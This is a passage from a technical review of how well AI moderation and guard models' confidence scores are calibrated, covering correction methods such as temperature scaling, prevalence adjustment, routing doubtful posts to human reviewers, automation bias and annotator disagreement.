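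ECEs from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and dataset. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Liu and colleagues report 33.8% and Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. Differences in prompts, data preparation or the definition of the ECE could each account for the gap. Model rankings also vary between papers. Llama Guard 3 is better calibrated than WildGuard in the table above, but worse in Safety-Flag. A platform choosing between two guards would learn more from testing them on a few hundred of its own posts than from either paper.

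At least one recent guard is much better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a guard for images and text that outputs only a label and has an expected calibration error of 4.3%. In the same tests, a guard that reasoned first placed 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust a threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

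### Stated confidence

The lower ECE of stated confidence in Safety-Flag is surprising at first, because a rating from 1 to 10 is much coarser than a probability. An older paper, *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), suggests a possible explanation. It tested three models of the time on implicit hate speech, which attacks a group without using slurs. Each confidence signal stayed within its own narrow range, whether the test set was easy or hard. Token probabilities from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B were mostly very high, while stated confidence was lower. On the hardest set, where GPT-3.5 made many mistakes, its stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.054 against 0.151 for token probabilities. On the easiest set, where it was almost always right, its token probabilities were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.144 for stated confidence.

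Stated confidence can have a low ECE because the numbers a model states most often happen to lie near its accuracy. The prompt may have encouraged those numbers, since it included six worked examples with confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%. Mixtral-8x7B, the third model, is an extreme case. Its stated confidence on the hardest set had an ECE of only 0.080, but was no better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones.

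Stated confidence is not always better calibrated than token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two were about equal. The questions covered general knowledge rather than moderation, but the result suggests that a platform that moderates in many languages should not assume a calibration check in English applies to the others.

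*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that how researchers set up a comparison can decide which confidence signal looks better, even when the model's answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reasonably asks researchers to state which signal they measured in every evaluation, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

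### Current frontier models

The best recent figures for large commercial models come from Ibrahim and Zaki's study of text labelling, and they cover only stated confidence. The table gives medians over 15 tasks for seven of the study's 19 language models.

| Model | ECE | Share of labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
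| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The Claude models rarely stated high confidence and were usually right when they did. GPT-5.6 Luna stated high confidence for most labels and was wrong about a third of those labels. Skill at the tasks does not explain the difference, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median F1. Some language models can now give a trustworthy confidence in words, but several widely used ones still cannot.

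Some results are much worse than the medians. When rating empathy in peer-support conversations, Claude Opus 5 was right 39% of the time and had an ECE of 0.514.

None of the 15 tasks involves judging whether a post breaks a platform's policy. The closest are spotting misinformation in headlines and predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic. Ibrahim and Zaki used implicit hate speech as a pilot task and left it out of the medians. That task remains difficult, with the best model's F1 averaging about 60 out of 100 across the categories of hate.

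*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) studies a task closer to moderation, in which seven models, including GPT-5.4, labelled 3,000 tweets. Across all seven, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was between 0.06 and 0.16 for hate speech and between 0.05 and 0.22 for offensive language. The error depends on which of four kinds of agreement the confidence is meant to predict.

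These studies do not cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models or test any frontier model on a platform's own policy with violations as rare as they are in practice. Hu did test GPT-5.4 mini, which was right on 85.6% of the Safety-Flag items, but OpenAI's interface does not expose its token probabilities, so there is no ECE to compare with those of the small models. Although the high ECEs in Safety-Flag are good evidence about the models Hu tested, they are weak evidence about the systems large platforms are now introducing.

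### Why confidence runs too high

How overconfident a model is depends partly on the difficulty of the task, because its confidence changes too little as tasks get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 general models several kinds of test. The models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on the easiest tests and most overconfident on the hard ones. In one test, a model had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, the models gave an average probability of 34%, but the true probability was under 10%.

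People show the same pattern. If moderation models do too, they will be slightly underconfident about open threats and far too confident about sarcasm, quotation and coded insults, which are the posts a reviewer most needs to see. The narrow confidence ranges that Zhang and colleagues found fit this account. However, the account is descriptive and does not explain where in a model's training the overconfidence comes from.

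One possible cause of overconfidence is training on single hard labels. A guard model typically learns from examples marked "safe" or "unsafe", with no record of how doubtful each case was. Training lowers the log loss, and this keeps pushing the model towards certainty because the loss continues to fall after the model has the label right. The loss is 0.105 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

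Hard labels alone need not cause overconfidence. If reviewers marked 70 of 100 nearly identical posts unsafe, the model would minimize its total loss by giving each one a 70% chance of being unsafe. But a model with enough capacity to memorize individual training examples can reach near certainty on all of them, and it may be equally certain about new posts, even though it is right about them less often.

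Lek and colleagues make the related argument that a guard which only has to predict one verdict token can rely on shortcuts, such as a suspicious phrase, and ignore the rest of the text. When they revealed prompts to several guards a piece at a time, the probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 100% as soon as such a phrase appeared. LLaDA-Guard's probability rose more gradually.

This evidence is suggestive but does not isolate the cause. Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, using the same weights, and its F1 fell on every dataset they compared. However, they report no calibration figures for that version and did not train a separate model to predict verdicts. Hu's results also fit the theory poorly, because the guard models, which were trained on verdicts, were on average better calibrated than the general-purpose models, which were not specialized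 for that task.

Even less direct evidence links preference training to overconfidence in moderation. Developers use this training to make a model produce answers that people rate highly, and raters may well prefer firm answers to hesitant ones. Testing the idea would require comparing the same model on moderation tasks before and after preference training, which none of the moderation studies above does. All six of Hu's general-purpose models had already learned to follow instructions, so Safety-Flag cannot show what they were like before. Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that the final stages of training at some companies now reward accurate self-assessment, which would help explain the results for Claude, but they did not test this.

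The evidence that unfamiliar content worsens calibration is stronger. Liu and colleagues had guard models label replies from ten different chatbots. The original Llama Guard, trained on replies by Llama models, had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from a chatbot called Solar. WildGuard, trained on replies from a wider mix of chatbots, averaged about 20% over the ten, while the Llama Guard and Aegis models, with narrower training, averaged between 25% and 32%. The guard models differ in other ways too, and Llama Guard 3 had no special advantage on Llama 2's replies, so variety in the training data is a plausible but unproven reason for the difference.

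Unfamiliar input does not always raise a model's confidence. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard model without special calibration training on items in varied formats, using a confidence threshold tuned on other data. About two-fifths of the items cleared the threshold, compared with roughly three-quarters for a version with calibration training. The first model was accurate on the items that cleared the threshold, but its low confidence scores would have sent most items to reviewers.

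A single word can also change the scores substantially. When Liu and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard a prompt containing only a space, it put the probability of "safe" at 75.5%. Replacing the space with "unsafe", which is also one of the guard's two labels, lowered that probability to 18.2%, although neither prompt contained anything to moderate. The same change lowered WildGuard's probability only from 99.5% to 92.0%. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text also improved their calibration. This intervention makes sensitivity to wording one of the better-supported causes of poor calibration, although the training could have helped in other ways.

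A guard can also mistakenly judge a reply by its prompt. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies. The average ECE of those two was still about 12% or more, so this fault can explain only part of the miscalibration.

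## Correcting confidence scores and sending doubtful posts to people

Post-hoc calibration corrects a model's confidence scores without retraining the model. Most versions need only a set of posts with known labels and a simple formula. Better scores do not by themselves make the model's labels more accurate, so a platform also has to decide which posts people should check.

### Temperature scaling

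Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference between their logits, called the binary logit. The quoted insult had a binary logit of 1.5, which gives 82% confidence, while a binary logit of 6 gives 99.8%. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9, which reduces a binary logit of 6 to 0.67 and the confidence from 99.8% to 66%.

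Hu chose the temperature that gave each model the lowest log loss on a random half of the Safety-Flag items, then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
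| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Llama's remained high, although a much larger temperature would have reduced it further. An extremely large temperature would give every label a confidence of about 50%, and since Llama was right 54% of the time, its ECE would be only about 0.04. But nobody could use those scores to tell which labels to trust, which is a good reason to choose the temperature by log loss instead of ECE.

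Temperature scaling never changes a label, because the larger of two logits is still larger after both are divided by the same number. Llama therefore still flags 85% of the harmless items. With two labels, scaling also keeps the posts in the same order of confidence, so a post with a binary logit of 6 still gets more confidence than one with a binary logit of 4, and confidence is no better or worse at ranking errors than before.

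The correction matters to a platform with a fixed confidence threshold. Llama reaches 95% confidence at a binary logit of 2.9 before the correction and 26.5 after it, so far fewer labels qualify for automatic action. A platform that always sends its least confident tenth of posts to reviewers would send the same posts with or without the correction.

### Corrections that can change labels

Contextual calibration needs no labelled posts. The operator gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's built-in bias. It then divides the probabilities for each real post by these and rescales them to add up to 100%. The original Llama Guard, for example, gives a space a 75.5% chance of being safe. If it gives a real prompt a 60% chance, the corrected figure is

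$$\frac{0.60/0.755}{0.60/0.755 + 0.40/0.245} = 33\%$$

and the label changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled posts. It treats any imbalance between the labels as bias, which is a poor assumption when violations are rare. Suppose a model gives posts an average 2% chance of violating the policy, and that average is accurate. The correction would raise a post's 10% chance to 84%.

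Liu and colleagues tried all three methods on guard models, with mixed results. When the guards labelled prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for five of six, by at most about three percentage points. For the sixth, WildGuard, it raised the average from 14.4% to 24.1%. When the input is just a space, WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This cut the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. When the guards labelled replies, contextual calibration worsened the calibration of seven of nine.

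Batch calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for all six guard models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unequal mix of safe and unsafe items in the test sets caused the increase.

Temperature scaling was the most dependable method for replies. It helped eight of the nine guards, but no guard's average ECE fell by as much as a fifth. The reductions were far smaller than in Hu's tests, probably because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. On XSTest itself, the original Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. A platform should expect results like Hu's only if it fits the temperature on posts like those the model will judge.

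An operator with labelled posts can also use Platt scaling, which multiplies the binary logit by one fitted number and adds another. Unlike temperature scaling, it can correct a general lean towards one label. However, it risks resolution collapse, in which scores bunch around a model's average accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw this with Platt scaling and two more flexible methods, and they recommend temperature scaling because it keeps the scores in the same order.

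Their own figures are less favourable to that advice. For GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, the Brier score was 0.157 after Platt scaling and 0.249 after temperature scaling, barely better than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 50%. GPT-5-mini was right less than half the time on these tasks, and temperature scaling can't lower a confidence score from above 50% to below it. Temperature scaling is therefore a sensible default only for a model that is usually right.

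Better training can make a separate correction unnecessary. The paraphrase training in *Guarding the Meaning* calibrated guard models at least as well as temperature scaling did.

### When the posts or their prevalence change

Any correction fitted on past posts relies on future posts being similar. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that when images changed severely, corrected image classifiers could be worse calibrated than uncorrected ones. Moderation models face such shifts whenever slang, news events or evasion tactics change.

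As the scores of Perspective and LLaDA-Guard showed, a change in prevalence alone can ruin calibration. An operator can work out the correction by counting posts. Take a model that is calibrated on a test set in which half the posts violate the policy. Among the posts to which it gives a 90% chance of violating, there are nine violating posts for each permitted one. On a site where 1% of posts violate, permitted posts are 99 times as common as violating ones, so the same score now covers nine violating posts for every 99 permitted ones. The true chance is 9 out of 108, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the calibrated probability on balanced data and π is the prevalence on the site, the corrected probability is

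$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)}$$

A post would need a score of 99.9% on the balanced scale to have a real 90% chance of violating the rules on this site. Scores for "permitted" become more reliable, so a post with a 90% score has a 99.9% chance of being permitted.

Correcting for a prevalence of 1% subtracts 4.6 from the binary logit. Temperature scaling can't do this because it only divides the logit by a constant. An operator has to apply the formula or fit Platt scaling on a random sample of posts from the site.

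The formula is valid only if violating posts look the same in both sets, and so do permitted posts. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes this case, called label shift, from covariate shift, in which the mix of posts changes but each kind of post keeps the same chance of violating. The two shifts need different corrections, and moving to a new platform may well cause both.

Operators also need to know the prevalence of violations. They cannot simply count flagged posts, because false alarms would inflate the figure. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) starts from a labelled sample, models how a classifier's scores relate to the true labels, and uses this to estimate the share of toxic comments in other data. The sample has to be large because, at a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 random posts contain only about ten violations.

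Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, if a model calibrated on a balanced test set gave a tweet a 90% chance of being hateful, the actual chance would be less than 3%.

### Choosing a model by the cost of its errors

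Prevalence also affects which model a platform should choose. Hu compares models by their expected cost per post:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B has a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, compared with 9.8% and 54.1% for OLMo-2-7B. If 1% of posts violate and both errors have equal weight, Qwen's weighted error is 0.99 × 0.186 + 0.01 × 0.087 = 0.185. The last column of the table is for a program that flags nothing.

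| Prevalence | Relative cost of a miss | Qwen2.5-32B | OLMo-2-7B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.137 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.185 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.228 | 0.368 | 0.500 |

Qwen has a lower total weighted error than OLMo on balanced data. At a prevalence of 1%, OLMo's total is lower because false alarms make up most of it, but Qwen's is lower again if a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm. The two totals are equal when a miss counts about 19 times as much.

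Hu concludes that OLMo is preferable when harmful content is rare, but the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has a tenth of OLMo's cost in the second row. OLMo never has the lowest cost of the three options, whatever the prevalence or relative cost. When misses are costly enough for OLMo to have a lower cost than flagging nothing, Qwen's cost is lower still. A platform that uses this formula should therefore include the option of flagging nothing, and should be suspicious of any relative cost that makes it the lowest-cost option.

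The formula assumes that the platform acts on every flag and that the error rates stay the same on its own posts. Sending some posts to people changes the calculation.

### Automating only the confident labels

Selective prediction means accepting the model's label when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the remaining posts to people. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given the penalties for errors and for declining. Coverage is the share of posts the system handles automatically. Selective risk is the error rate among those posts. Lower coverage should reduce the risk, and it does so quickly if the confidence scores rank wrong labels below correct ones.

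The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes this in one number. An evaluator sorts the *N* labels from most to least confident, computes the error rate *R*(*k*) among the top *k* for every *k*, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(k)$$

A lower AURC is better. Suppose a model gets one of five labels wrong. If the wrong label has the lowest confidence, the five error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, and the AURC is 0.04. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, and the AURC is 0.46. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. Ordering the labels at random would give an AURC of 0.2 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

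Hu reports the following error rates when the models' token probabilities decide which labels to automate.

| Model | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 80% | Error at 50% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 |
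| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 |

Sending half the posts to human reviewers cuts Gemma's error rate on the other half from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's error rate is still 24.7%, although its ECE was among the lowest of the six models. Many of OLMo's misses have high confidence scores, so no threshold on those scores will send them to a reviewer.

To set the threshold, a platform needs labelled posts that it has not used for anything else. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks a threshold so that the selective risk stays below a chosen level with high probability. Such guarantees require a lot of data. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen automated labels, the platform can still only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 1%. The guarantee also no longer holds when the posts change.

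No large platform can have people check half its posts. Where violations are rare, it may be better for reviewers to check the posts most likely to violate than those where the model's confidence is lowest. Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall on their tweets, but about half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. Those figures imply that roughly one in 22 of the top-scoring tweets was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. The scores came from older classifiers, including Perspective. GPT-5.1, which gave only a label, caught most of the hateful tweets but with very low precision.

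Tonneau and colleagues then simulated reviewers who worked down a list ordered by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, review prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. This suggests that even a classifier too imprecise to act alone can be useful if the platform pays for enough reviewers.

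### Predicting which labels are wrong

Instead of relying on one confidence score, a platform can train a second model to predict whether the first one's label is right. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the advertising-technology company Zefr, built such an escalation model with a form of linear regression. It combines three kinds of evidence:

- the moderation model's token probabilities, including the margin between the top two answers
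- its stated confidence
- whether it answered that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy did not settle the case

The last kind also helps with routing, since posts with unclear evidence can go to senior reviewers and gaps in the policy can go to the people who write it.

The escalation model improved error ranking for all seven moderation models tested on a set of 1,680 English texts. With GPT-4o mini, the probability that a right label scored higher than a wrong one rose from 84% to 93%. The share of labels sent to people fell from 37% with the best single signal to 16% with the escalation model, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

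The reported saving is too large because the cost formula counts some of the benefit twice. It adds about $0.94 for every missed error and $0.60 for every review, but it also subtracts $0.94 for every error a reviewer catches. If each error is counted only once, the total is about $127, the same as it would be with no review. The published figures imply that about 95 of the 148 labels sent to people, or 64%, were wrong. Review saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed labels are wrong, because a review costs 64% as much as an error.

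On the same basis, using the best single signal would cost about $229, so the escalation model is still much better at choosing what to review. Whether the review is worth paying for depends on the cost assigned to an error. Bachar and colleagues based that cost on lost customers, and a platform that counted harm to users would probably set it far higher.

On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, error ranking improved for some models but became clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the method needs labelled examples for each new model.

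Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested whether such predictions work on unfamiliar content. Their predictors see only the text and the guard's label, so they can be used with commercial guards that don't reveal probabilities. They trained each predictor on 12 of 13 safety datasets and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each dataset in turn. For three guards, the best predictors reduced the AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. But the predictors' probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.206 at best.

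This kind of predictor can therefore help decide what to review first on a new platform, but its scores are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. If the platform tolerated errors in 10% of automated labels, it could automate only 24% to 36% of the guards' decisions. These figures are optimistic because Faulkner and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test results, which a platform would not have in advance.

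### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Bachar and colleagues assume that a reviewer corrects every wrong label. This is unlikely if the reviewer can see the model's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

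Overconfident scores can lead people to accept more of an AI's mistakes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photo showed. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. In all three groups the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. People followed wrong suggestions 41% of the time when the AI was overconfident and 28% when it was calibrated. The overconfident AI improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points and the calibrated one by 12. Only 26% of the people working with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high.

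In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each practice answer. Most now recognized the overconfidence and followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more correct ones, and their overall results did not improve. Correcting the scores therefore seems better than warning reviewers about them.

Guessing a city is very different from judging a post against a policy, and professional moderators may be more careful. As a rough illustration, suppose they behaved like these participants. Gemma would mislabel 173 of 1,000 posts. At 50% coverage, 42 of these errors would be in the automated half and 131 would go to reviewers. Perfect reviewers would leave 42 errors in total. Reviewers who accepted 28% of the wrong labels would leave 79, and those who accepted 41% would leave 96.

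When reviewers miss some errors, a label must also be more likely to be wrong before review is worthwhile. If reviewers catch a share *q* of the errors they see, and a review costs *r* times as much as an error, review is worthwhile only when the chance that the label is wrong exceeds *r*/*q*. With Bachar and colleagues' *r* of 0.64 and a *q* of 72%, that chance would have to be at least 89%. With a *q* of 59%, review would never be worthwhile, because *r*/*q* would exceed 1.

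Confident wording can have a similar effect to a high score. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. People relied heavily on confidently worded replies in all five languages, and they were more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. If a platform shows reviewers a model's written reasons, it can't assume that a word like "probably" will make them equally cautious in every language.

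In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI's advice helped people check legal requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most, and the gains from following good advice outweighed the losses. However, the AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, so following it was usually wise. Escalated posts are different because the platform selects those the model is most likely to get wrong.

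This is a reason to hide the model's label and score from reviewers of escalated posts. Asking reviewers to answer before seeing them may not be enough, since participants in Li and colleagues' study did so and still switched to wrong suggestions. Hiding them means losing the model's help, but that help is least useful on these posts. For the hardest cases, Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews, along with targeted training and clear guidelines, because human reviewers make mistakes even without misleading AI suggestions.

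## What calibration means when people disagree about the label

Calibration compares a model's confidence with a correct label, but people often disagree about whether a post is hateful. Most test sets choose the label by majority vote among a few annotators, the people who label the posts. In the public dataset HateXplain, three annotators marked each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the annotators disagreed on 49% of the training posts. Among the disputed posts in the test set, 43% split the annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". If a platform bans hate speech but allows offensive language, such disputes decide whether a post stays up.

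### How majority labels penalize an accurate score

Suppose 60% of annotators call each of 100 posts hateful, so the majority label is "hateful" for all 100. One model labels every post hateful with 60% confidence, and another with 100% confidence. Both match the majority label every time, so the first has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40 and the second has an ECE of zero. If the evaluator instead compares each label with one randomly chosen annotator's answer, the first model's ECE is zero and the second's is 0.40, apart from sampling noise.

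| Confidence in "hateful" | ECE against the majority | ECE against a random annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

The example assumes enough annotators to make the majority label certain. If 60% of a large population would call a post hateful, a random panel of five will have a "hateful" majority only 68% of the time. Measured against the majority labels of such panels, the first model's ECE is 0.08 and the second's is 0.32. The distortion is therefore worst in datasets with many votes per post, which also record disagreement best.

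Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the majority label is the wrong standard for calibration on tasks where disagreement is inherent. In their view, a classifier that predicts exactly how people's answers divide should count as perfectly calibrated. ECE instead treats it as miscalibrated, because its top label always matches the majority while its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. The classifier could lower its ECE only by misrepresenting how people judge.

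One test of this used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. A classifier that reported the human vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that chose the majority label only 74% of the time, had a better ECE of 0.14.

### Matching the distribution of answers

As an alternative, Baan and colleagues measure how far a model's probabilities are from the vote shares on each item:

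$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \big|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\big|$$

Here *f* is the model's probability for label *c*, and π is the share of people who chose it. With two labels, the measure is the gap between these two percentages. In the example, it is 0 for the model with 60% confidence and 0.40 for the one with 100%. The measure needs no bins and gives a result for every post, but it needs many votes per post, because three annotators can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

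Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the vote shares almost exactly on fewer items. As Baan and colleagues also found, a random sample of 20 votes predicted the full 100 far better than RoBERTa did, with or without scaling.

Some of the remaining error comes from fitting the temperature to majority labels. In the 100-post example, every majority label is "hateful", so fitting to them pushes confidence towards 100%. If an operator instead uses one random annotator's answer for each post, about 40 of the labels are not "hateful", and log loss is lowest at 60% confidence.

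Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested both kinds of fitting on ChaosNLI, measuring ECE against the answers of randomly drawn annotators. Two models had ECEs of 28% and 36% before correction. A temperature fitted to majority labels reduced these to about 11% and 12%, and one fitted to a single annotator's answer per item reduced both to about 3%. A platform can therefore fit this correction without paying for several labels per post, as long as it keeps individual answers and not just vote results. It still needs several labels per post to check whether a model can identify the posts people disagree about.

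### Whether models can predict disagreement

A model can learn how much people disagree on average without learning where they disagree. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. Five people rated each comment's severity, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. A small language model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the vote shares. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.182, and a more flexible correction fitted to the vote shares lowered it to 0.144. Also retraining the model on the vote shares lowered it only slightly further, to 0.137. The best achievable score was about 0.069 rather than zero, because five votes are a small sample of opinion.

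The model's uncertainty was hardly better than chance at identifying comments that people disagreed about. When a disputed comment was paired with a clear one, the model was less certain about the disputed one 54% of the time, although it made errors almost twice as often on disputed comments. Still, for deciding what to send to reviewers, ranking comments by the annotators' actual disagreement worked no better than ranking them by the model's confidence. When people reviewed the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence, the model was right on 77% of the rest.

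Bisharat and colleagues therefore recommend using confidence to choose comments for review and showing reviewers the predicted split of opinion. They did not test whether seeing the split helps reviewers. Since overconfident scores can lead people to accept an AI's mistakes, a platform should test this display before adopting it.

Without special training, larger general-purpose models can estimate how annotators will split, but not very well. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 combinations of model size (8 to 671 billion parameters), prompt and reasoning method on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. In more than 90% of comparisons, asking a model what percentage of annotators would apply a label gave a closer match to the actual split than running the model ten times and counting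 its answers.

Reasoning models trained on problems with one correct answer did worse than comparable conventional models in 82% of comparisons on posts that strongly divided people. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the reasoning models usually responded as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

The lowest average error on divisive hate speech posts was 17.0 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have done at least as well, because the minority on each of these posts was between a third and a half, so that answer could never be more than 16.7 points off. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models did not know that the posts had been chosen for being divisive, but it shows how little they could tell about the size of each split.

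Adding labelled examples to the prompt does not reliably improve predictions. It usually helped on a random sample of Ni and colleagues' hate speech posts but made predictions about chatbot preferences worse. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts with examples often failed to capture the full range of human judgements on hateful and offensive language.

Training on vote shares works better. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The models first learned from reference reasons that pointed out why people might disagree. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good reasons and a confidence close to the vote share. If 60% of annotators call a post offensive, the confidence part of the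 reward is 1 for answering "offensive" with 60% confidence and 0.6 for answering "offensive" with 100% confidence. Answering "not offensive" with 60% confidence earns 0.8, so this part of the reward can be higher for a minority label given with low confidence than for the majority label given with full confidence.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 3,057 posts, each labelled by about five people. Distance is the average gap between the model's probability and the vote share, and correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together.

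| Training | Accuracy | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| Majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 | 0.63 |
| Majority labels, reasons and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.67 |
| Full method | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.75 |

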